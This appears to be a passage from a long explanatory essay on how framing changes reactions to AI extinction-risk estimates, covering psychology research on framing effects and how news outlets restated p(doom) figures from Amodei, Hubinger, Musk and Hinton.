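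Someone told there is a 10 percent chance of human extinction from AI cannot make the Milan students' mistake, because there is only one figure. If that person reacts differently to a 90 percent chance that AI does not cause extinction, there must be another reason. The Dutch experiment and other studies of single attributes are therefore more relevant to most statements about p(doom) than the much better-known lung cancer problem.

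Listeners can misread forecasts for several dates by adding them together. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5 percent by 2030 and 12 percent by 2040. These figures are cumulative, so the 12 percent includes the 5 percent, and the chance that the catastrophe comes between the two dates is 7 percent. A listener who takes the 12 percent as an additional risk will arrive at 17 percent by 2040. If the forecaster also gives 20 percent by 2050, the listener's total becomes 37 percent, nearly twice the actual estimate.

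In the lung cancer problem, the wrong totals came to more than 100 patients, and about half of the people in the cumulative group of study 3 noticed that something was wrong. A listener who makes the same mistake with this forecast gets a total of 37 percent, which looks reasonable, so they have no similar reason to suspect an error.

The error could also reverse a comparison between policies, as it did between surgery and radiation. For example, one policy might carry a 10 percent risk of catastrophe by 2030 and 12 percent by 2040, and another 2 percent by 2030 and 15 percent by 2040. The first policy has the larger early risk but is safer over the whole period, with a total risk of 12 percent rather than 15. Someone who adds each policy's two figures gets 22 and 17 percent and prefers the second. In the survival frame, the chance of avoiding catastrophe falls from 90 to 88 percent under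 the first policy and from 98 to 85 percent under the second. People are unlikely to add those numbers, and they can easily compare the policies at 2040.

None of these medical experiments tested such a forecast, and people may understand it better than the lung cancer figures. A listener could easily take 32 deaths to be in addition to an earlier ten. But because humanity can go extinct only once, the listener may realize that both percentages refer to the same event with different deadlines. However, "catastrophe" often covers events that could happen more than once, and then the percentages are as easy to misread as a count of patients.

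Listing only the new risk, as Macchi and Zulato did with deaths, removes one ambiguity but can introduce another. In a forecast of 50 percent by 2040 and 75 percent by 2060, the risk of a catastrophe between those years is 25 percent as seen from today. But if none has happened by 2040, the risk over the next 20 years is 50 percent, because 25 points are half of the 50 that remained. "A 25 percent risk between 2040 and 2060" could mean either kind of risk. A listener who wrongly takes it to assume no catastrophe before 2040 would calculate a total of 62.5 percent by 2060 instead of 75.

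## Why would equivalent wording change a judgment?

The misreading that Macchi and Zulato found cannot explain why a single figure, such as "a 10 percent chance of extinction", might cause more alarm than "a 90 percent chance of survival". Psychologists have proposed four other explanations. People may feel losses more strongly than equal gains, react to what a word like "die" brings to mind, keep only the rough meaning of a number, or treat the speaker's choice of words as a clue to what the speaker thinks.

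Under all four explanations, the extinction frame should usually be more alarming, which makes the explanations hard to tell apart. They differ on what would strengthen or weaken the effect, and on whether a listener who responds to the wording is making a mistake.

### Prospect theory

Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory, published in 1979, describes how people actually choose under risk. It holds that people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from a reference point, which the framing can change. Readers who learn that 90 of 100 patients survive may compare this with all 100 dying and count 90 lives gained. Readers who learn that 10 die may compare this with all 100 living and count 10 lives lost.

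A value function then converts the size of each gain or loss into a measure of how good or bad it feels. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Risky choice framing with various problem descriptions*, describe its shape: it flattens as gains or losses grow, and it is steeper for losses than for gains. Tversky and Kahneman estimated the numbers in 1992 from people's choices between gambles for money. For a gain or loss of size *x*, their estimates give:

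- value of a gain = *x*^0.88
- value of a loss = −2.25 × *x*^0.88

Because the exponent is below 1, each additional unit counts for a little less than the one before. The loss weight of 2.25 means a loss feels a bit more than twice as bad as an equal gain feels good.

In the lung cancer problem, surgery has a disadvantage during treatment (90 survivors against 100) and an advantage at five years (34 survivors against 22). The value function gives these differences:

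| | Survival frame | Mortality frame |
|---|---|---|
| Surgery's disadvantage during treatment | 57.5 − 52.4 = 5.1 | 17.1 − 0 = 17.1 |
| Surgery's advantage at five years | 22.3 − 15.2 = 7.1 | 104.0 − 89.8 = 14.2 |

The same ten patients count for 5.1 units as survivors and 17.1 units as deaths. Someone who gave these two dates equal weight would choose surgery in the survival frame, where 7.1 is more than 5.1, and radiation in the mortality frame, where 17.1 is more than 14.2. The curve causes this switch because it makes the first ten deaths feel like more than the twelve between 66 and 78. The loss weight does not cause it, since it multiplies both mortality figures and leaves their ratio the same.

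This calculation illustrates the theory and is not fitted to anyone's choices. It applies numbers estimated from bets to lives, and the result depends on which dates the reader considers. With the one-year figures added, radiation is ahead in both frames, by 2.7 units in the survival frame and 14.8 in the mortality frame. Surgery still does better in the survival frame than in the mortality frame, as it did in 1982, but the theory alone cannot predict what share of people would choose it.

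Extinction differs from a count of deaths because it always kills everyone, so the 10 in "a 10 percent chance of extinction" is a probability. Prospect theory handles probabilities with a separate weighting function, which overweights small probabilities and underweights large ones. On the 1992 estimates, a 10 percent chance of a loss is weighted as about 17 percent, and a 90 percent chance of a gain as about 71 percent, which is 29 points short of certainty. By these weights alone, the *survival* frame makes the danger look larger. The loss weight raises the 17 to about 38, so the mortality frame makes it look larger, as usual.

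Prospect theory predicts more alarm in the extinction frame only if people weigh the loss at least 1.7 times as heavily as the equivalent gain. Tversky and Kahneman estimated that they do for modest sums of money. Human extinction is a very different kind of loss, so prospect theory is a weaker guide to statements about p(doom) than its fame suggests.

### What the words bring to mind

For attribute framing, Levin and colleagues offered a simpler explanation that involves no reference point or arithmetic. "Lean" makes people think of the good qualities of meat and "fat" of the bad ones, and these thoughts affect their rating. In the same way, "survive" might make people think of recovery, and "die" of a funeral.

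The main support for this explanation is that the effect occurs regularly and in a consistent direction. Sher and McKenzie, in the encyclopedia entry *Framing Effects*, call the tendency to rate things higher under a positive description robust across a large range of experiments. In one of these, people gave more money to a research team after reading about its successes than after reading about its failures. The taste test in the beef experiment also fits this explanation, because people who have eaten the meat have more than the label to think about.

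Attention seems to matter too. *The Role of Attention in Attribute Framing* (2018) found that explicitly shifting people's attention eliminated the framing effect, while a subtler shift reduced it only moderately. It concludes that attention and association work together. A reader who sees "10 percent die" thinks about dying partly because the sentence does not mention the 90 percent who survive.

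On its own, the associative account does not specify how readers combine the word with the number. They must do so somehow, because "ten percent survive" is not comforting even though "survive" is a comforting word.

The exact complement of "AI causes human extinction" is "AI does not cause human extinction", which still contains the frightening word. If associations drive the effect, "a 90 percent chance that AI does not cause extinction" should reassure people less than "a 90 percent chance that humanity survives". The other explanations do not obviously predict this difference. Even "survival" may not be very comforting, since people seldom talk about surviving something unless it could kill them.

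### Fuzzy-trace theory

According to Valerie Reyna and Charles Brainerd's fuzzy-trace theory, which they applied to framing in 1991, people usually decide by the gist, or rough meaning, of what they read rather than by exact figures. They use the simplest gist that separates the options. The simplest kind is categorical, such as "some" against "none". People move on to "more" against "less", and then to the numbers, only if that fails.

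In the disease problem, the sure option reduces to "some people will be saved" and the gamble to "some people will be saved or no one will be saved". The options differ only in the possibility that no one is saved, so people avoid the gamble. When the same outcomes are described as deaths, the sure option becomes "some people will die" and the gamble becomes "some people will die or no one will die". The options now differ only in the possibility that no one dies, which favors the gamble.

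In 2010, Anton Kühberger and Carmen Tanner tested fuzzy-trace theory against prospect theory by giving 558 people in the United States and Europe four problems about the environment. In one, a disease threatens 12 species of fish. The sure option saves 4 species, and the gamble offers a one-third probability that all 12 survive and a two-thirds probability that none do. For some participants, the researchers deleted the second half of the gamble's description. Under prospect theory this should change nothing, because an outcome of zero has a value of zero, but under fuzzy-trace theory it should remove the framing effect, because both options now mean "some fish survive". Other participants read only the second half, and for them both theories predict a large framing effect.

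Zhou and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,119 people in China. The table shows the percentage who chose the gamble:

| Description of the gamble | 2010, positive frame | 2010, negative frame | 2021, positive frame | 2021, negative frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 30% | 61% | 44% | 65% |
| Zero outcome deleted | 52% | 48% | 57% | 54% |
| Only the zero outcome | 23% | 78% | 31% | 76% |

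Deleting one logically redundant phrase removed the effect in both studies, and deleting the other enlarged it to between 46 and 55 percentage points. This is hard to explain with prospect theory, but the gist account predicts it.

Zhou and colleagues ran two more experiments, each with about 900 people, in which they varied the numbers. The pattern was the same whether the probability was 25, 47 or 72 percent. It also hardly mattered whether the gamble was worth about a fifth less than the sure option or a fifth more. With complete descriptions in the positive frame, 44 percent chose the poor gamble and 50 percent the good one. The difference should have been larger if people were calculating what the options were worth, although each participant answered every version and some may have repeated their earlier answers.

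Even so, Zhou and colleagues think it would be unwise to reject prospect theory based on these results. The theory does not cover how people fill in information that a description leaves out. A reader told only that there is a one-third probability that all 12 species survive might assume that a few would survive otherwise, and so evaluate a better gamble than the one the researchers intended.

The gist account fits the lung cancer result quite well. In the mortality frame, "some die" during surgery and "none die" during radiation, which is the kind of contrast people notice first under this account. In the survival frame, patients survive with either treatment, so the reader has to compare the numbers.

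In the case of AI, the gist of "a 10 percent chance of extinction" might be "humanity could die out", and the gist of "a 90 percent chance of survival" might be "we will probably be fine". The first is more alarming. But the gist of a 5 percent chance of extinction is also that humanity could die out, so halving the risk should barely reduce the alarm. Prospect theory predicts a clear reduction, because the decision weight falls from about 17 percent to about 11 percent. If people respond to the gist, then in the extinction frame they will give little credit to a policy that halves the risk and a great deal to one that claims to eliminate it.

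### Information leakage

The fourth explanation develops the objection that a speaker's choice between equivalent wordings can be evidence. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, call two frames information equivalent only when a listener can learn nothing relevant to the decision from the speaker's choice between them. Experiments usually use frames that are logically equivalent but not information equivalent.

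The argument applies Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. Suppose a patient thinks there is an even chance that 10 deaths in 100 is worse than usual for an operation of this kind. Suppose also that physicians quote the death rate for 60 percent of the operations that are worse than usual and 30 percent of the others, and quote the survival rate for the rest. A patient who reasons correctly should then put the chance that the operation is worse than usual at 67 percent (0.6 divided by 0.9) after hearing "10 percent die" and at 36 percent (0.4 divided by 1.1) after hearing "90 percent survive," even though both statements give the same death rate.

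This argument works only if speakers behave as it assumes, and in 2003 Craig McKenzie and Jonathan Nelson found that they do. People were more likely to describe a treatment by its mortality rate when that rate was above a reference level, and listeners could work out the reference level from the description. Sher and McKenzie then tested speakers with dice, which have no good or bad side. Each participant rolled a die with either five black faces and one white or the reverse. When black came up three times in six rolls, 83 percent of those with a mostly white die reported the number of blacks, compared with 36 percent of those with a mostly black die. Participants tended to report whichever color had come up more often than expected.

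To test listeners, the same researchers gave people a full glass of water and an empty one, asked them to pour water from one to the other, and then asked for either "a half-full cup" or "a half-empty cup". People who were asked for a half-empty cup were more likely to hand over the glass that had started full. Follow-up questions showed that they had no idea what the experiment was about, so they were picking up the hint without thinking.

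Speakers' wording reveals their opinions as well as their reference levels. In another experiment, participants read about a research team that was either brilliant or hopeless but had the same success rate in both versions, and then described the team to a supervisor. They were much more likely to give the brilliant team's record as a success rate. Positive wording therefore works as a mild recommendation, and someone who rates a team higher after hearing its success rate is responding to that recommendation.

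None of this proves that the inference causes the framing effect, because people could draw the inference and be swayed by something else. An experiment in *The Role of Implicit Information in Choice Architecture* (Leong, 2020) comes closer to showing this. One group read a description in a positive or negative frame and wrote down what they took to be the usual level. A second group received those guesses along with a complete, unframed description of the same thing. The guesses alone reproduced a framing effect. In a related experiment, people who knew a lot about basketball showed a smaller framing effect when they judged a player, but not when they judged a medical treatment. They already knew what a normal shooting record looks like, so they had less need to infer it from the frame.

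Recent work on a different kind of wording also suggests that framing effects come from inference. "Girls are just as good as boys at math" expresses equality but treats boys as the standard. In *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) used statements about invented groups to test how well people detect such implications. People who were better at detecting them were more likely to credit the group in the "boys" position with more natural talent. If framing effects came from inattention to meaning, one would expect the opposite.

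Whether leakage explains risky-choice framing is much less clear, and Sher and McKenzie say they do not know. They found that speakers' wording revealed their preferences in the disease problem. When asked to present the sure option to a committee, 81 percent of the people who preferred it described it in terms of lives saved, compared with 48 percent of those who preferred the gamble. But almost everyone described the gamble in a mixture of good and bad outcomes, unlike the text of the standard experiment, so the result does not apply directly to that experiment.

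For p(doom), the leakage account gives a fairly precise prediction. Most people presumably assume that humanity will survive the next few decades. A 10 percent chance of extinction is far above that reference level, so a speaker would naturally mention extinction. Someone who instead says "a 90 percent chance of survival" sounds as if they had expected worse, and the listener may take the figure as good news. The effect should be greatest among people who don't know what estimate is normal, which is nearly everyone because published estimates vary so widely.

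### Words that point toward an outcome

The hint is often stronger when speakers state a probability in words rather than numbers. "There is some chance she will come" and "it is doubtful she will come" can express similar probabilities, but only the first suggests setting a place for her. Such phrases draw attention either to the event happening or to it not happening, a property psychologists call directionality.

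Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, compared verbal and numerical forecasts using a story about a financial adviser. The adviser said that a stock was "unlikely" to rise substantially or, for other participants, that it had "about a 20% chance" of doing so. Participants imagined not buying the stock, learned what it did and rated the adviser. If the stock rose, the adviser who had given a number was rated more credible. If it fell, the adviser who had said "unlikely" was rated more credible. For high probabilities ("likely" or "about a 70% chance"), the format made no difference. The pattern was the same in both experiments, which had 258 and 601 participants.

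Collins and Mandel attribute the difference to the advice people inferred from the forecast. "Unlikely" emphasized that the stock might not rise, which people took as advice not to buy, so they credited or blamed the adviser for the outcome. "About a 20% chance" was ambiguous because the number is low but the phrase is about the stock going up. If people think few stocks rise that much, 20% may even sound like a recommendation to buy. In the second experiment, how clear the recommendation seemed, together with whether it turned out well, predicted the adviser's credibility far better than the accuracy of the stated probability did.

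When asked what percentage "unlikely" stood for, participants gave an oddly high average of 48, perhaps because some of them gave the chance that the stock would *not* rise. The word and the number may therefore not have conveyed the same probability. The experiments also compared words with numbers and did not compare complementary numbers with each other, so they bear only indirectly on survival and extinction frames.

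The ambiguity of low numbers matters for p(doom) because most of the contested estimates are low. A forecaster who thinks the chance of extinction is 10 percent could truthfully say that AI is unlikely to cause extinction, which sounds as if it is fine to carry on. The same forecaster could say that there is a 10 percent chance of extinction. To people who expect no extinction at all, this sounds like a warning, even though the forecaster has recommended nothing in either case.

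### Is it a mistake to respond to the frame?

Changing a judgment in response to equivalent wording is traditionally considered an error because it violates description invariance. McDonald and colleagues give a version of this argument that does not depend on any theory of choice. If people judge an act right in one frame and wrong in an equivalent one, at least one judgment is wrong, even if nobody can tell which, so the process that produced them is unreliable. They are writing about moral judgments, but the reasoning applies just as well to someone who finds a risk tolerable at "90 percent survive" and intolerable at "10 percent die".

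Thinking harder does not seem to reduce framing effects much. In *Deep Thoughts and Shallow Frames*, LeBoeuf and Shafir (2003) asked half of their participants to justify their choices and measured how much each person enjoys thinking. Neither was associated with smaller framing effects when people saw only one frame. A defender of invariance can take this as a sign that the flaw is deep, but it is also what one would expect if the response were reasonable.

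The argument from unreliability assumes that the frames give the listener the same information and that there is only one correct answer. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025), in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, reject both assumptions. Leakage undermines the first, because the listener can infer something from the speaker's choice of frame. *On glasses half full or half empty*, an article on the philosophy of language, also supports restating invariance to allow for leakage.

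Their objection to the second assumption is newer. Standard theories require a person's preferences to be complete, meaning that for any two options the person either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. McKenzie and colleagues see no reason why a rational person's values should be that precise. Someone might value a hat at somewhere between $10 and $20, with no exact figure in mind. If this person turns down the hat at $15 under one description and buys it under another, neither choice goes against their values, because $15 is within that range. Few people have a precise figure for what they would give up to reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe, so some of the difference between frames could be harmless in the same way.

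McKenzie and colleagues add that a response can be wrong in the laboratory and still come from a habit that works well elsewhere. They compare such responses to an illusion in which two drawn tabletops look different but are identical on the page. People see a difference because their visual system treats the drawing as a scene with depth, which is nearly always correct. A man who lost his sight at age three and regained it 40 years later does not see the illusion, but he also has trouble interpreting ordinary scenes.

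Imprecise values only partly excuse judgments that change with wording. Tversky and Kahneman's gamblers made two choices that each looked acceptable but together left them $10 worse off for certain, and vague values don't justify that. Imprecision also makes people easier to steer. If any answer within a range is permissible and the wording determines which one a person gives, whoever picks the wording has considerable control over the answer. The outcome may then suit the speaker more than the listeners, even though no single listener has made an error.

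Public opinion does not settle the question either. McKenzie and colleagues report that participants often see nothing unreasonable in giving different responses to different frames, and that hearing arguments for and against invariance barely changes their minds. Kahneman and Tversky's participants, by contrast, felt they should be consistent when they noticed that their answers to the disease problem conflicted.

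### Frames chosen at random

An experiment can separate some of these views by choosing the wording with a coin toss and telling listeners so. The wording then carries no information about what anyone believes, so listeners who used it only as a hint about the speaker's beliefs should stop responding to it.

Leong asked 439 students to imagine recruiting for a basketball team. They read that a player "made 40%" or "missed 60%" of his shots. Some learned that a fellow recruiter had chosen the phrase, and others that a computer had picked it at random. Students rated the player higher when they read "made 40%", and the effect was about as large when the computer had chosen the phrase as when the recruiter had.

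Two further experiments used a package of ground beef with a torn label. In one version, the tear had removed the words about fat, so the friend who read the label aloud could hardly avoid saying "85% lean". In another, the friend deliberately used the description that was missing, which should have made the choice of words more revealing. Neither change affected the size of the framing effect.

These results count against the idea that listeners consciously reason about why the speaker chose a phrase. Leong suggests that the inference is automatic, and borrows a comparison from Sher and McKenzie in which Bob may know that a nervous disorder turns up the corners of Sue's mouth and still have the impression that she is happy. This is plausible, but it makes the leakage account compatible with either result, whereas the associative account directly predicts the observed one, since "missed"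 is an unpleasant word no matter who picks it. And listeners who know the frame is random can't justify responding to it by appealing to leaked information, so their response is an error even by Sher and McKenzie's standard, unless their values were too vague to settle the rating.

Leong's last experiment gave the opposite result. In each of 73 pairs of students, the speaker saw two cups and described the first as partly full or partly empty. The listener, who saw neither cup, guessed whether the first was fuller or emptier than the second. When both earned points for a correct guess, listeners guessed "fuller" 76 percent of the time after a "full" message and 33 percent after an "empty" one. When the speaker earned points for wrong guesses, listeners no longer treated the frame as a hint, and guessed "fuller" 51 percent of the time after a "full" message and 50 percent after an "empty" one.

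So people can ignore a frame when they have a reason to distrust the speaker and many rounds of practice. The game does not show that a distrusted frame loses its emotional effect, because the listeners guessed water levels rather than judging how good or bad anything was. How the question was asked also mattered. When Leong reversed it to ask about the second cup, cooperating pairs settled on the opposite code as often as the expected one.

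In an experiment about extinction, researchers could tell participants that a coin toss had decided whether a forecast mentioned extinction or survival, then ask how worried they thought the forecaster was and how worried they were themselves. If the frame changed only their own worry, associations or loss aversion would be the more likely cause. If it changed neither, the usual framing effect would come from what people infer from a speaker's choice of wording.

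Outside the laboratory, people who state a p(doom) choose their words rather than tossing a coin, and many of them want something from the listener, such as support for regulation or patience with a product. A frame is good evidence of what a speaker believes only when the speaker is trying to inform. A listener who suspects the speaker is trying to persuade is in a position closer to the second half of Leong's game, and has good reason to work out the probability of the opposite outcome before reacting.

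## Is "a 90 percent chance of survival" what is left after a 10 percent chance of extinction?

A 90 percent chance of survival is what is left after a 10 percent chance of extinction only if "survival" just means that AI has not wiped out humanity. In public, people usually pair the chance of disaster with something more cheerful, such as the chance that things go well. Journalists restating an estimate also tend to drop "more than", the date or the condition attached to it. After any of these changes, the positive and negative versions are different claims, so someone who reacts differently to them may be responding to the difference in meaning.

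### What else the 90 percent contains

Five years after lung surgery, a patient is either alive or dead. A living patient may not be well, but few people would take "90 percent survive the operation" to mean that 90 percent recover fully.

The possible results of advanced AI don't divide so neatly. Suppose a forecaster gives these probabilities, which are invented:

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
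| AI causes human extinction | 10% |
| Permanent disempowerment: people survive but never regain control of their future | 10% |
| Mixed: people stay in control, with large benefits and serious harms | 40% |
| Good | 40% |

The forecaster can then make several positive statements, each with its own number:

| Positive statement | Correct probability | Exact complement |
|---|---|---|
| AI does not cause human extinction | 90% | AI causes extinction, 10% |
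| Humanity survives and stays in control | 80% | Extinction or disempowerment, 20% |
| AI goes well | 40% | AI does not go well, 60% |

Each row is a fair restatement. The mistake is to combine the negative half of one row with the positive half of another, as in "a 10 percent chance of extinction and a 90 percent chance that AI goes well". This forecaster puts the chance of a good future at 40 percent, so the 90 percent figure more than doubles it. The same mistake can also exaggerate the danger. "A 60 percent chance that AI does not go well" is true here, but a listener who takes it to mean a 60 percent p(doom) will think the risk of extinction is six times the forecaster's estimate.

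Even "a 90 percent chance that humanity survives" is slightly wrong, because the 90 percent also includes futures in which something other than AI, such as a nuclear war or a pandemic, kills everyone first. "AI does not cause human extinction" covers those futures but is awkward, which is probably why people seldom use it.

Omitting a few words can move a statement from one row to another. In September 2026 Samuel Marks, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction "(or similarly bad outcomes)". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) includes the parenthesis. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) ends the quotation at "extinction". With the invented numbers, the full version could cover 20 percent of futures, while the shortened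 one covers 10 percent.

*Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, on a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". People could permanently lose control of AI and still be alive, so his warning differs from the headline's warning of extinction.

### "Really, really badly" and "really, really well"

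At a conference in Washington in September 2025, the journalist Jim VandeHei asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for his p(doom). Amodei said he hated the term, then gave a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75 percent chance that they go "really, really well". Axios, in *Amodei on AI*, explains p(doom) as the probability that AI destroys humanity, which is a narrower outcome than things going "really, really badly".

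The two figures add up to 100, so they leave no probability for outcomes in between. Amodei was answering a question on a stage, and he probably estimated the chance of the bad outcome, subtracted it from 100 and described the remainder optimistically. He could believe that a technology this powerful will end in either disaster or triumph, and that middling results are too unlikely to mention. But he has also predicted that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs, so he evidently expects serious trouble short of catastrophe.

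In an earlier answer, according to Fortune (2023), Amodei guessed that things would go "really well" but saw a risk of "maybe 10% or 20%" that they would go wrong. He avoided the problem by putting no number on the good outcome, which left room for mixed ones. The magazine commented that the answer would comfort or terrify people depending on whether they see a glass as half full or half empty.

Reporters then changed the negative half of the 2025 answer. Windows Central's *Anthropic CEO warns of a 25% chance* reports it as a 25 percent chance of "AI dooming us all", and adds that Amodei therefore sees a 75 percent chance that it won't. Those two outcomes are exact complements, but Amodei had given the chance of things going "really, really badly", not the chance that everyone is doomed. If that includes disasters that leave survivors, his estimate implies a chance of doom below 25 percent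 and a chance of avoiding it above 75 percent.

TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* rewords the outcome as a "society-ending disaster". Royle (2026), in *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out*, says the future in question is "our existence". Both Royle and Axios's *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) leave out the 75 percent. Amodei had given both frames, but a year later many readers saw only the negative one.

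Elon Musk changed his own estimates in a similar way. *Elon Musk says there’s a 10% to 20% chance* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024) reports that he told an investment conference in Riyadh that AI was "most likely going to be great", with a 10 to 20 percent chance that it "goes bad". He later spoke of "only a 20% chance of annihilation" and an 80 percent chance of a good outcome. Annihilation is much narrower than going bad, yet he gave it 20 percent, the top of his earlier range. The remaining 80 percent is the chance of a good outcome only if every future without annihilation is good.

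By saying "only," Musk presents 20 percent as less than one might have feared, so listeners need not infer his attitude from the frame. He uses the vocabulary of the extinction frame but means the statement as good news.

### "More than 10 percent"

The most widely reported estimate of 2026 came from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (making AI systems act as humans intend) at Anthropic. After Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives", Hubinger replied on X that he and his colleagues earnestly believe AI could kill all humans. He added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) reproduces the post.

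Hubinger's "more than 10 percent" is a lower bound on the risk of extinction, so it implies a less than 90 percent chance of avoiding it. His estimate is compatible with an 11 percent risk or a 50 percent risk, and so with an 89 percent or a 50 percent chance of avoiding extinction. Restating it as "a 90 percent chance of survival" makes it more optimistic than his words allow.

Listeners can reasonably narrow the range a little. Somebody who believed the risk was 60 percent would be unlikely to describe it as "more than 10 percent", so Hubinger's own figure is probably not that high. But this inference depends on how people choose their words, so it is much less reliable after a reporter has changed the wording.

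Some outlets kept the bound. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* has both the bound and the ten-year period in its headline. So does the BBC's report as quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026), though it uses "greater than" instead of "more than". Maxwell's headline omits "more than", which turns a minimum into a single estimate. In *Here's how AI could kill us all*, Axios reduced the claim to a "non-zero chance", which would be true even if the risk were one in a billion. Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind chose a bound like this deliberately, telling Royle that the chance is "not zero" and that anything more precise would be a guess. The complement of "not zero" is that survival is not certain, which hardly anyone would dispute.

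Ranges and upper limits also need care. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize-winning AI researcher, has given a 10 to 20 percent chance of extinction. His chance of avoiding it is therefore 80 to 90 percent, with the more pessimistic figure first. Axios reports that Musk has put the risk "as high as 20%", so the chance of avoiding it is at least 80 percent. Keeping "as high as" and changing only the number would give "as high as 80 percent", which turns a minimum into a maximum.

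An accurate survival version of Hubinger's estimate, "less than a 90 percent chance that humanity avoids extinction", may not be very reassuring. "Less than" draws attention to the shortfall, much as "unlikely" draws attention to an event not happening. "A 90 percent chance of survival" is more comforting partly because it omits "less than".

### Dates and conditions

Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", but he gave no probability. Hubinger gave a probability for the next ten years, which run to September 2036. Axios' report on Coxon, Hubinger and Marks opens by merging the two periods into a warning that AI "could destroy humans this decade". The headline of Chen (2026), *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, attributes Hubinger's number to Coxon and moves it to 2030, although the article quotes both men correctly.

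Changing the date makes a large difference. If the risk over the decade were exactly 10 percent and spread evenly, the risk by the end of 2030, a little over four years after the post, would be about 4.4 percent, less than half of what the headline implies. Hubinger may not think the risk is spread evenly, but his post gives no figure for 2030.

Leaving out the date has a less predictable effect. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* has no date in its headline, and 650 KENI's *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could 'Kill All Humans' Soon* (2026) replaces both the date and the number with "soon". Readers will overestimate the danger if they imagine the next year or two, and underestimate it if they take an undated "90 percent chance of survival" to mean permanent survival, because surviving one decade does not guarantee surviving the next. If every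 decade carried a 10 percent risk, the chance of surviving a century would be about 35 percent.

Leaving out the time period also makes different estimates look alike. According to NDTV, Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20 percent, given in a BBC radio interview in 2024, covered three decades. Royle includes that period, but Axios omits it when citing Hinton as evidence that others have long shared Hubinger's position. If the risk is spread evenly over the three decades, Hinton's range is about 3.5 to 7 percent per decade, which is below Hubinger's minimum.

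The CBS headline is also ambiguous because "a more than 10% chance AI could kill all humans", read strictly, is about what AI will be capable of. The complement is that AI could *not* kill all humans, which is a much stronger claim than that it will not. Hubinger's two sentences are easy to misread this way because "it" in the second refers to something that "could" happen in the first. He almost certainly meant the chance that AI will kill all humans.

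Maxwell's first sentence also adds a condition that is not in Hubinger's post. It attributes to Hubinger a 10 percent chance that AI kills everyone "without proper safeguards", which suggests that proper safeguards would remove the risk. Hubinger was estimating what will happen given whatever safeguards people manage to build, and he added that Anthropic does not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

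Christiano, by contrast, attached a condition. In the Axios article on the extinction debate, he expects people to lose control permanently if they build superintelligence without more robust alignment, and says most people could die if that happens.

If a probability of extinction depends on a condition, the matching probability of survival depends on the same condition. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there is an even chance that companies build superintelligence without better safety methods. Extinction has a probability of 18 percent if they do and 2 percent if they don't, so the overall risk is 10 percent. The chance of survival is then 82 percent if they do, 98 percent if they don't, and 90 percent overall. Without the conditions, people who hear only "an 18 percent chance of extinction" will think the overall risk is nearly twice what it is, while those who hear only "a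 98 percent chance of avoiding extinction" will think there is almost no danger.

A probability is also the estimate of a particular person or group. The Information's *Why An Anthropic Researcher’s Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire* omits the percentage and describes Hubinger's warning as a statement of what "his company believes". Hubinger wrote "we" about the possibility of extinction, but he called the estimate personal.

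### Comparisons with aircraft

To explain why Hubinger's estimate caused such alarm, Axios asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety telling passengers before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that Boeing does not yet know how to make it safe. Axios argued that hardly anyone would accept such odds from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor.

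Comparing a 10 percent chance of extinction to a plane with a 10 percent chance of crashing uses the mortality frame, but it also supplies a reference point. Passengers expect practically every flight to land safely, and fewer than one commercial flight in a million ends in a fatal accident. With that reference point, the survival frame isn't reassuring either, because few people would board a plane with "a 90 percent chance of landing safely". Listeners who know the usual level of risk should also have less to infer from the frame.

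A subheading in the Tom's Hardware article puts the risk just below the chance of the New York Jets, an American football team, reaching the 2026 playoffs. This makes roughly the same probability sound like a long shot in a game. TechRadar compared Amodei's 25 percent to a car with a one-in-four chance of exploding every time the driver turns the key. But Amodei was describing a single outcome, whereas a driver who started that car ten times would have only a 6 percent chance of surviving.

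The Boeing version is more careful on this point because it concerns a generation of aircraft, not each flight. It also reflects Hubinger's view, reported by Maxwell, that today's models pose little risk and more capable ones are the danger. Its weakness is that an aircraft maker's figure would normally rest on tests and flight records. Axios notes that inside AI companies, a 10 percent p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Gold (2026) objects to publishing such numbers, partly because they imply evidence that does not exist.

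Defenders of the comparison can reply that not knowing the risk doesn't justify taking it. Regulators don't let an airline carry passengers on a new plane just because nobody knows how likely it is to crash, and passengers, unlike the people at risk from AI, choose to fly. This is a serious argument about the burden of proof, but it does not depend on whether the figure is given as a 10 percent chance of extinction or a 90 percent chance of survival.

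A one-in-ten chance of death is sometimes acceptable. Most participants in the 1982 experiment accepted those odds from surgery, even when they were stated as a chance of dying. A cancer patient still faces risk after refusing treatment, whereas an airline passenger can stay home and lose little. Whether AI is more like the operation or the flight depends on how dangerous the future would be without it, which none of these estimates measures.

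## Does the effect appear when the risk is human extinction?

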